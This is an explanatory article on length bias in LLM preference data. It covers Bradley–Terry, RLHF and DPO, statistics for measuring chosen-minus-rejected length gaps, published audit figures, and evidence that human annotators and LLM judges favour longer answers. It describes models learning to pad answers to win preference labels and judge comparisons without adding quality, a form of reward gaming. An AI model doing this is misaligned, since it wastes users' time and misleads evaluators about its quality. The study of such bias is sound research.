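# Response length in preference datasets, and how longer chosen answers teach models to pad

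## What is a preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers train a large language model on such datasets late in its development, when it can already write fluently and follow simple instructions, to bring its answers closer to what people want. In many of these datasets the better-rated answer tends to be longer, so a model trained on them may learn to write longer answers whether or not they contain more information.

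A short answer to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" is "100 °C, or 212 °F." A padded answer is "Great question! Water's boiling point is something many people wonder about. At sea level, water boils at 100 °C, which is the same as 212 °F. So if you heat water at sea level, it will boil once it reaches 100 °C." Both are correct, but the padded answer is about eight times as long and adds no facts.

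If an annotator prefers the padded answer, the label records only that choice. It doesn't record the reason, how strong the preference was, or whether either answer was any good. The annotator may have liked the greeting or the full sentences, or may have assumed the longer answer was more careful. A model can't determine the reason from a single pair, but from a hundred thousand pairs it can learn whatever regularly distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including properties that nobody meant to reward.

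Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, distinguish features of an answer that a model should learn to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, from spurious features, to which it should stay indifferent. They list formatting, style markers and length as spurious. By their test, a dataset is clean if someone who could see only one spurious feature, such as which answer has bullet points, would guess the preferred answer correctly half the time. Bullet points can be common in a clean dataset, as long as they don't help predict which answer is preferred. Length is less clearly spurious than bullet points, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete.

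### Where the labels come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The preferred answer in a pair is the chosen response, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_r$. (Many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winning and losing.) These labels are relative, so both responses in a pair can be good or both can be poor.

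A human annotator, another language model (an "LLM judge") or a fixed rule can decide which response is chosen and which is rejected. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes ranking by human annotators or LLM judges as the standard arrangement.

The best-known example of human labelling is InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The instructions for labelling the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A different set of instructions, for the final evaluations, counted "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among the marks of a helpful answer. The contractors who produced the training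 labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a label depends partly on who gave it.

Developers use an LLM judge mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. To turn scores into pairs, a developer takes a high-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used this method with GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of roughly $10,000.

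A rule can replace the judge by labeling each answer according to which model wrote it, without anyone reading the text. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took every chosen response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and every rejected response from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, using size as a stand-in for quality. They acknowledge that the rule is noisy because the smaller model will sometimes give the better answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same rule with a much larger size gap, 32 billion parameters against 0.6 billion, over 200,000 prompts. The developers also had a practical reason for using the rule, since a judge works best with answers from many different models, and few open models that write out their reasoning were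 available. For the Olmo version that answers without such reasoning, they mixed pairs made by the rule with pairs from an LLM judge.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Labels are yes-or-no facts about pairs, while training works more easily with a number for each answer. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of preferring one answer to the other:

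$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the padded answer about boiling water has a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability of preferring the padded answer is 0.73. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

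Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the formula assumes that only differences in reward matter and that preferences are transitive, and that people's actual choices violate both assumptions. Preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, someone may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. Annotators also differ in their preferences, and a single reward function has to average over them. Developers still use the formula, mostly because it is simple, and both common training methods start from it.

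### Training through a reward model

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a copy of this model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer in place of a next token. This copy is the reward model, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its own weights. They fit it to the pairs by minimising the average of

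$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded label, turned into a penalty. With rewards of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the label favours the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when it favours the other. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

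$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the padded answer, the logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward falls from 2 to 1.7. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, and because without it the policy may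 converge on a single high-scoring answer.

Most training in this stage uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer depending on whether its reward is above or below what a second network, the critic, predicted, and it limits how much one update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in full, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

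The KL penalty is no longer universal. The Olmo 3 developers dropped it from their version of GRPO, citing common practice, to let the policy move more freely. But their rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction-following and from an LLM judge, not from a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

### Training directly on the pairs

RLHF trains a reward model and then uses it to train the policy, which writes new answers throughout its training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls DPO and its descendants direct alignment algorithms, which update the policy on the preference data itself.

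The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above. For any reward function, the policy that maximises that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with a high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice, but Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

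$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

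| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{D}$ | the preference dataset; $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its pairs |
| $x$ | the prompt |
| $y_c$, $y_r$ | the chosen and the rejected response |
| $\pi_\theta$ | the policy, whose weights $\theta$ training adjusts |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | the frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point |
| $\beta$ | the strength of the tie to the reference model |
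| $\sigma$ | the logistic function |

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if the answer is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. When training starts, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards become 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626.

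Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly get more weight than pairs it already ranks correctly. The procedure doesn't identify which property of the chosen response earned the label. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the loss can respond to length as well as content.

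DPO also differs in how it ties the policy to the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi observe that it guarantees the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, which they link to a greater tendency to overfit. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, so its loss doesn't measure whether the policy has begun to produce answers unlike any in the dataset.

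### Win rate

To find out whether either kind of training helped, developers usually compare the new model with a baseline. Both models answer the same prompts, and a human or an LLM judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new model's answer, so 120 wins on 200 prompts is a win rate of 60%. Ouyang and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning as their baseline, because its performance was near the middle of the range.

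A win rate is meaningful only for a particular baseline, set of prompts and judge. Like the training data, it is made up of one preference per prompt. If the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the model, its bias towards an irrelevant feature can teach the model to produce that feature and then raise the model's win rate for producing it.

### Length, length bias and padding

An answer's length is the number of tokens in it, which software can count without anyone reading the answer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) write it as $|y|$ in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

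Length bias is the tendency of an annotator, judge, reward model or policy to prefer longer answers more than their quality explains. A third answer to the question about boiling water might be "100 °C, or 212 °F. The boiling point drops with altitude, to about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." An annotator who prefers this to the short answer has picked the longer text, but perhaps only for the extra fact. Choosing the padded answer over the short one is stronger evidence of length bias, but the annotator might simply like friendly greetings. Showing length bias requires many comparisons and some way to hold quality fixed.

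Padding is text that makes an answer longer without making it more correct, complete or useful. Park and colleagues describe the problem of verbosity as answers growing longer "without necessarily improving the actual quality". A token count can measure only the growth. Identifying padding also requires judging whether the added words help the person who asked, and that can vary from person to person. The sentence about altitude is padding for a pupil filling in a worksheet, but it may be the most useful part of the answer for someone cooking at 3,000 metres.

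## How is the length gap measured, and how large is it?

For a single pair, the length delta is the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one:

$$\Delta = |y_c| - |y_r|$$

A dataset has a length gap if its deltas tend to be positive. This can happen because the chosen response is a little longer in most pairs, or because it is far longer in a few. Auditors use different statistics to look for a gap, and the same dataset can seem badly skewed by one and nearly balanced by another.

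Ten made-up pairs are enough to show the problem. Their deltas, in tokens and in ascending order, are:

$$-60,\ -20,\ -5,\ 0,\ 10,\ 15,\ 30,\ 80,\ 250,\ 900$$

### Mean, median and standard deviation

The deltas add up to 1,200 tokens, so the mean delta is 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. This mean overstates the usual gap, because only two pairs have a delta above 120. Their deltas, 250 and 900, account for 1,150 of the 1,200 tokens. The other eight pairs together account for 50, which adds only 5 tokens to the mean. The two large pairs are the tail of this dataset, the small share of pairs with very large deltas.

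The median is 12.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. It describes an ordinary pair much better than the mean does, but it doesn't reflect how far the tail extends. If the largest delta were 9,000 instead of 900, the median would still be 12.5. An auditor who wants to know about both ordinary and extreme pairs needs both the mean and the median, and a mean far above the median is a quick sign of a long tail on the positive side.

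The standard deviation measures how widely the deltas scatter around their mean. Here it is 272 tokens, but it mostly reflects the 900-token pair, which accounts for 82% of the sum of squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is more useful for checking whether a mean could be due to chance. With ten pairs this scattered, the standard error of the mean is about 90 tokens, so a mean of 120 could easily be luck. In a dataset with more than 100,000 pairs, even a tiny mean delta of 4 tokens can be well beyond chance.

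Many audits report separate statistics for chosen and rejected responses rather than statistics on the deltas. The difference between the two means always equals the mean delta, but the difference between the two medians can differ from the median delta. Suppose three chosen responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens and their rejected partners have 290, 90 and 190. The medians are 200 and 190, a difference of 10, but the deltas are −190, 110 and 110, with a median of 110.

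Standard deviations are also hard to carry over. For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), a collection of dialogues that human annotators labelled, Park and colleagues give standard deviations of 74.0 tokens for chosen responses and 73.3 for rejected ones. The standard deviation of the deltas depends on how closely the two lengths in a pair move together:

$$s_\Delta = \sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2 - 2\rho\, s_c s_r}$$

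Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the two standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the lengths of the two responses in a pair. The deltas in HH would have a standard deviation of 104 tokens if the lengths were uncorrelated, and 74 tokens if the correlation were 0.5. Some correlation is likely, since a prompt that calls for a long answer will often get two long responses. Two overlaid histograms, one of chosen lengths and one of rejected lengths, have the same weakness, because they don't show which responses were paired.

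### Percentiles

The 80th percentile is the value that 80% of the deltas don't exceed. In the ten-pair example, it is 80 if the software takes the eighth-smallest delta and 114 if it interpolates between the eighth and the ninth. Both figures are below the mean of 120. The difference between the two methods disappears in large datasets.

*Olmo 3* reports the 80th percentile of the length gap before filtering, a measure that one extreme pair can't change much. It was 538 tokens for pairs that a GPT model judged, and 564 for pairs with a large model's answer as chosen and a small model's as rejected. In one pair out of five, then, the chosen response was longer by more than about 400 words.

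A high percentile alone doesn't establish a gap. If the 80th percentile were 538 and the 20th were −538, the dataset could be balanced, with chosen responses much longer in some pairs and rejected ones longer by the same amount in others. A lower percentile helps distinguish this case from a length bias. In the ten-pair example, the 20th percentile is −8 and the 80th is 114 (both interpolated), so the deltas clearly lean toward longer chosen responses. The Olmo 3 developers don't report a matching lower percentile, but they describe their unfiltered pairs as having a length bias, with significantly longer chosen responses.

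### How often the longer answer wins

A simpler approach counts how often the chosen answer is longer, ignoring by how much. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls its version "length heuristic agreement", defined as the accuracy of always predicting that annotators preferred the longer answer. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

In the ten-pair example, the chosen response is longer in six pairs, shorter in three and equally long in one. Agreement is 67% (6 out of 9) if an auditor drops the tie, and 65% if the tie counts as half a success, as in the formula that Curci and colleagues use for spurious features in general. The share of all pairs with a longer chosen response is 60%. The choice of measure matters most when many answers are short, because short answers often have the same length. In one set of pairs that Curci and colleagues audited, the chosen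 response was longer in 47.7% of cases and the median delta was exactly zero. At most half of the deltas can then be negative, so at least 2.3% of the pairs must be ties.

Values below 50% are informative too. If the longer answer wins only 40% of the time and there are no ties, picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, and a model could learn to prefer short answers from such data. Curci and colleagues therefore report whichever direction of a feature predicts the label better.

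Agreement is easy to interpret and has no unit, but it counts a length difference of 10 tokens the same as one of 900. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues checked, the length rule worked best on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, where it was right 63.1% of the time. Answers in RLCD average only 45 tokens, so the chosen response is probably only a few words longer in most of the pairs where the rule was right.

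An overall figure can also conceal differences between kinds of prompts. Curci and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs that two fixed models wrote independently. For any yes-or-no feature of an answer, the accuracy of guessing the label from that feature within a group of prompts is

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. Take "longer than 300 tokens" as the feature. Suppose that on coding prompts 70% of chosen and 40% of rejected responses exceed 300 tokens, and that on chat prompts the shares are reversed. Within each group the feature predicts the label 65% of the time. If the groups are equally large, 55% of chosen and 55% of rejected responses exceed the limit overall, and the pooled accuracy is 50%. An auditor would see no gap, but a model can usually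 tell a coding prompt from a chat prompt, so it could learn to write long code answers and short chat answers.

### Correlation between length and score

To calculate how closely scores rise with length, an auditor needs answers scored by a judge or a reward model, not just preference labels. The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how near the points lie to a straight line. Singhal and colleagues used it on reward models, which it suits better than dataset audits. They correlated the lengths of eight answers to the same prompt with their rewards, then averaged the result over many prompts.

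It is important to compare only responses to the same prompt. If half the prompts in a dataset ask for an essay and half ask for a date, and the essays happen to score higher, length and score will correlate across the dataset even if length makes no difference within either group.

Like the mean, Pearson's correlation is sensitive to the tail. Suppose a judge scored both answers in each of the ten example pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen response won by 1 point in nine pairs and by 4 points in the 900-token pair. The correlation between the length delta and the winning margin is 0.96, which looks nearly perfect. Without that one pair, the margin is the same for a delta of −60 as for one of 250, so there is no relationship. The correlation also has no unit, so it doesn't show how many tokens are involved.

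### Tokens, words and characters

Tokens are the natural unit for studying training because the model assigns probabilities to tokens. But a token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and model families use different ones. Nobody can reproduce a count exactly without knowing which tokenizer was used. *TOUMAII* (2026), which describes 4.5 million preference pairs for teaching models to call software tools, names Granite 4.0 as the tokenizer behind its length plots.

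Character and word counts don't depend on a tokenizer, and they can be roughly converted to tokens. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a small synthetic dataset built around difficult prompts, has an average response length of 5,305 characters or around 1,300 tokens, which is about four characters per token. At that rate, the mean delta of 120 tokens in the ten-pair example is about 490 characters, which looks larger but is the same gap.

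Converting between tokens and characters works for averages over ordinary English prose. It can fail badly for single pairs, because code, numbers and many languages other than English take more tokens for the same number of characters. For example, a chosen response in code might have 300 tokens and 900 characters, while the rejected response in prose has 250 tokens and 1,000 characters. The chosen response is then 50 tokens longer but 100 characters shorter, so whether it counts as the longer answer depends on the unit.

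Two teams measured the length gap in HH in different units, so their results can be checked against each other. Park and colleagues found that chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 3.9. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of 16, and a mean difference of 2.87 words. At four characters per token, 3.9 tokens is about 16 characters, so the two measured gaps are almost the same.

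They disagree on the lengths, however. At the same rate, 79.6 tokens is only about 320 characters, a third of what Oprea and Bâra found. Oprea and Bâra probably measured the whole of each HH record, which contains the earlier turns of the dialogue as well as the final answer. The earlier turns are the same for both responses, so including them lowers the percentage difference without changing the delta. The chosen responses are 5.2% longer by Park and colleagues' figures and 1.7% longer by Oprea and Bâra's. *TOUMAII* avoids the confusion by plotting the conversation history separately from the two responses.

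### Differences and ratios

The length gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which dataset looks worse. In Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of Reddit posts, chosen summaries are on average 2.7 tokens longer than rejected ones. In the preference data for Tülu 3, chosen responses are 2.6 tokens longer. But the summaries are about 35 tokens long and the Tülu responses about 440, so the chosen response is 7.7% longer in TL;DR and 0.6% longer in the Tülu data.

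Differences and ratios can also rank individual pairs differently. In the ten-pair example, suppose the pair with a delta of 900 has a chosen response of 1,200 tokens and a rejected one of 300, while one of the small pairs has a chosen response of 12 tokens and a rejected one of 2. The first pair has the larger difference, but the second has the larger ratio (6 against 4), even though its chosen response is only a short sentence and its rejected one a bare number. Differences are better for measuring how much extra text people have to read, and ratios are better for comparing datasets whose answers have very different lengths.

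Averaging raw ratios is a mistake because they aren't symmetric. If the chosen response is twice as long in one pair and half as long in another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and their mean is 1.25, which suggests a gap where there is none. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, since $\log 2$ and $\log 0.5$ cancel. A logarithmic axis likewise makes ratios symmetric in a plot, and *TOUMAII* uses one because its token lengths span several orders of magnitude.

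### Cut-offs

Answers are usually capped at a maximum length at some point between when models generate them and when a paper reports their lengths. The cap affects the longest answers most.

A training program may cut every response to a fixed number of tokens, so an audit of the original files can describe different data from what the model was trained on. With a limit of 512, the 1,200-token response in the example shrinks to 512 and its delta falls from 900 to 212. If all the other responses are shorter than the limit, the mean delta drops from 120 to 51, while the median and the share of longer chosen responses stay the same. If the rejected response in that pair had also exceeded 512 tokens, the pair would count as a tie.

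Limits also apply when models write the answers. Curci and colleagues let their models generate at most 2,048 tokens and discarded any answer that hit the limit, to keep truncation from distorting the comparison. Their statistics therefore leave out the longest answers. In the preference data Geng and colleagues made with small, weak models, the chosen responses were generally shorter than the rejected ones. They suspect that the weakest models sometimes repeated the same tokens until they reached the maximum. Doubling the limit would double the length of such an answer and make the mean delta more negative, without any change in the models or the prompts.

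### What audits have found

The table lists published figures for data not filtered by length. Where a source gives separate figures for chosen and rejected responses, the difference follows in brackets. In the lower rows, the first model named wrote every chosen response and the second wrote every rejected one.

| Dataset or pair of models | Audit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 | Length heuristic agreement | 55.7% |
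| Stack | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 | Length heuristic agreement | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 | Length heuristic agreement | 63.1% |
| Anthropic HH | Park and colleagues, 2024 | Mean, tokens | 79.6 against 75.7 (+3.9) |
| | | Median, tokens | 57 against 51 (+6) |
| Anthropic HH | Oprea and Bâra, 2026 | Mean, characters | 956 against 940 (+16) |
| | | Median, characters | 739 against 716 (+23) |
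| Reddit TL;DR | Park and colleagues, 2024 | Mean, tokens | 37.9 against 35.2 (+2.7) |
| | | Median, tokens | 36 against 34 (+2) |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Geng and colleagues, 2025 | Mean, tokens | 443.9 against 441.3 (+2.6) |
| Olmo 3, GPT-judged | *Olmo 3*, 2025 | 80th percentile of deltas, tokens | 538 |
| Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | *Olmo 3*, 2025 | 80th percentile of deltas, tokens | 564 |
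| OLMo 2 1B preference data | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Longer chosen; median delta, characters | 55.3%; +64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 81.7%; +510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 81.5%; +524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 87.0%; +723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 47.7%; 0 |
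| OLMo 2 32B and a smaller OLMo 2 | Curci and colleagues, 2026 | Same | 43.8%; −8 |

In datasets from before 2025, chosen answers are slightly longer on average than rejected ones. The difference in HH is about three words. Park and colleagues kept pairs with extreme length differences, so the gap isn't small because outliers were removed. It is also small relative to the ordinary variation in length: the mean difference is about 5% of the standard deviation of response lengths in HH, and about 20% in Reddit TL;DR. Oprea and Bâra describe the differences in HH as strongly concentrated around zero, with only rare large disparities.

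Singhal and colleagues audited three datasets whose labels come from different sources. Human annotators labelled the WebGPT pairs, which are long answers to open-ended questions. Stack's labels come from upvotes on technical questions on Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a model wrote the preferred and dispreferred answers under different instructions, such as an added request to be unhelpful. All three datasets favour longer answers, though Singhal and colleagues call the imbalance slight and caution that it doesn't fully account for the length bias. Their reward models were most confident on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, so a dataset that favours the longer answer in close to 50% of pairs can still contain a subset from which a model easily learns to prefer length.

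The newer datasets differ much more from one another. Curci and colleagues audited several that share the same prompts, taken from OLMo 2. Many models had originally answered these prompts, with an LLM judge picking the winners, and Curci and colleagues had various pairs of models answer them again. The share of pairs with a longer chosen response ranges from 44% to 87%. Since the prompts didn't change, the difference must come from which models wrote the answers and how the labels were assigned. Picking the longer answer matches the label in almost nine out of ten cases when two Gemma models wrote the answers, but does no better than chance, or slightly worse, when two OLMo models did.

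Two audits include the same combination of models, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters against Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. Curci and colleagues found a median delta of 524 characters, or roughly 130 tokens, and *Olmo 3* reports an 80th percentile of 564 tokens. The audits used different prompts and length limits, so the two figures don't describe a single distribution. Still, they suggest the same pattern as the ten-pair example, where the typical delta is moderate but a sizeable minority of pairs have a far larger one.

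In some datasets, the rejected response is more often the longer one, and at least one dataset was deliberately built that way. *OffsetBias* (2024) presents this dataset, which is meant for training LLM judges. In most of the existing judge models' training sets that the paper covers, the chosen response was more often the longer one.

The general method behind a dataset isn't enough to predict its length gap. The preference data for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all include pairs from versions of the UltraFeedback method. The mean delta in Tülu 3 is under 3 tokens. In the OLMo 2 data the chosen response is longer in 55% of pairs, and in the GPT-judged Olmo 3 pairs a fifth of the deltas exceed 538 tokens. These are different statistics, and a mean near zero can result from large deltas in both directions. But the Olmo 3 developers also changed the method by using a newer judge and newer models,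 making sure that weak models answered every prompt, and always taking the worst answer as the rejected one.

UltraFeedback has four scored answers to each prompt, so datasets made from the same scores can have quite different length gaps, depending on which answers are paired. Suppose the four answers have 400, 350, 300 and 150 tokens, in order from the highest score to the lowest. Pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 250 tokens, and pairing the best with the second best gives 50. Yin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as the Olmo 3 developers now do, while other developers draw the rejected answer at random from the remaining three.

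Selecting pairs from a finished dataset has a similar effect. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) presents a method that selects pairs by difficulty, measured as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. The method kept 10% of Skywork-Preference, a public preference dataset, and the responses in that subset were significantly longer on average than those in the full dataset. Length measurements from the published dataset would therefore have poorly described the pairs used for training.

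## Why are chosen responses longer?

A chosen response may be longer because a person or an LLM judge compared two answers and preferred the longer one. It may also be longer because of how developers built the pair, even if nobody compared the answers. Olmo 3's preference dataset contains both kinds of pair.

### Human annotators

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had people and GPT-4 judge the same 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and the human annotators favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Answers had a limit of 300 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect that very long ones contained gibberish, because many models write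 poorly in these languages.

Longer answers may have won more often for reasons other than length. The answers came from 30 models of very different ability, and if the better models also wrote more, their answers would have won on quality. Watts and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that people liked friendly wording, good formatting and explanations with examples, all of which add length. The task may also have encouraged quick judgments. Most annotators found comparing two answers easier than scoring one, partly because they didn't have to examine every aspect in detail.

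Experts also tend to prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. The winning answers were systematically longer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could check whether the winners were also safer.

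In about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, the chosen response scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness 46.0% of the time, and no higher on accuracy 39.0% of the time. Nearly all of these cases were ties, since the chosen response scored lower in only 4.0% of comparisons on harmlessness and 2.1% on accuracy. A clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds, and length may be one of them.

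Long answers also failed more often, with clinicians giving a negative harmlessness score to 49.7% of them and 22.6% of short ones. But these figures pool different questions, and questions with long case descriptions also had more failures (36.9% against 22.0%). Difficult cases probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so the figures don't show that extra length makes an answer dangerous.

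Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from features of the answers. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is zero when the features don't help. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, and a set of "surface" features gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731, only 0.18 more than accuracy and harmlessness alone, so the two sets overlap heavily. The 0.588 can't be used as an estimate of length bias, because the surface set includes not only length but also the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which are reasonable grounds for preferring an answer.

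### LLM judges

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on whether LLM judges prefer longer answers. The team took three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and generated 100 answers to each with one small model. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a draw unless both verdicts agreed. When the word counts differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. Saito and colleagues cautioned that this didn't establish a bias, because they had no ground truth and the longer answers might have been better.

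GPT-4 usually agreed with the human labels in HH when people had chosen the longer answer, but agreement was low when they had chosen the shorter one. A measure based on this difference, which would be zero for a neutral judge, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Even this comparison can overstate the bias, because human labels contain errors. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people identify the better answer 75% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 82% of the labels that favour the longer answer and 67% of those that favour the shorter one. The difference is 0.15, even though the judge has no length bias. The values for the two GPT models are more than twice as large, so label errors of this size wouldn't fully explain them.

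Two measurements from 2026 give very different pictures of newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert labels. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and no judge exceeded 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead tested five judges on pairs in which one answer contained added filler. A positive score means that the judge favoured the longer answer. Norman and colleagues had tested the same five models:

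| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict on MT-Bench | Preference for the longer answer on padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two columns have different scales, and they don't rank the judges similarly either. The padded pairs test length bias more directly, since the main difference between the answers is the filler. MT-Bench answers differ in many other ways, so a preference for length can be hard to detect. Correlations this close to zero are also a little surprising, because an accurate judge should show a positive correlation if longer MT-Bench answers are better even slightly more often than not.

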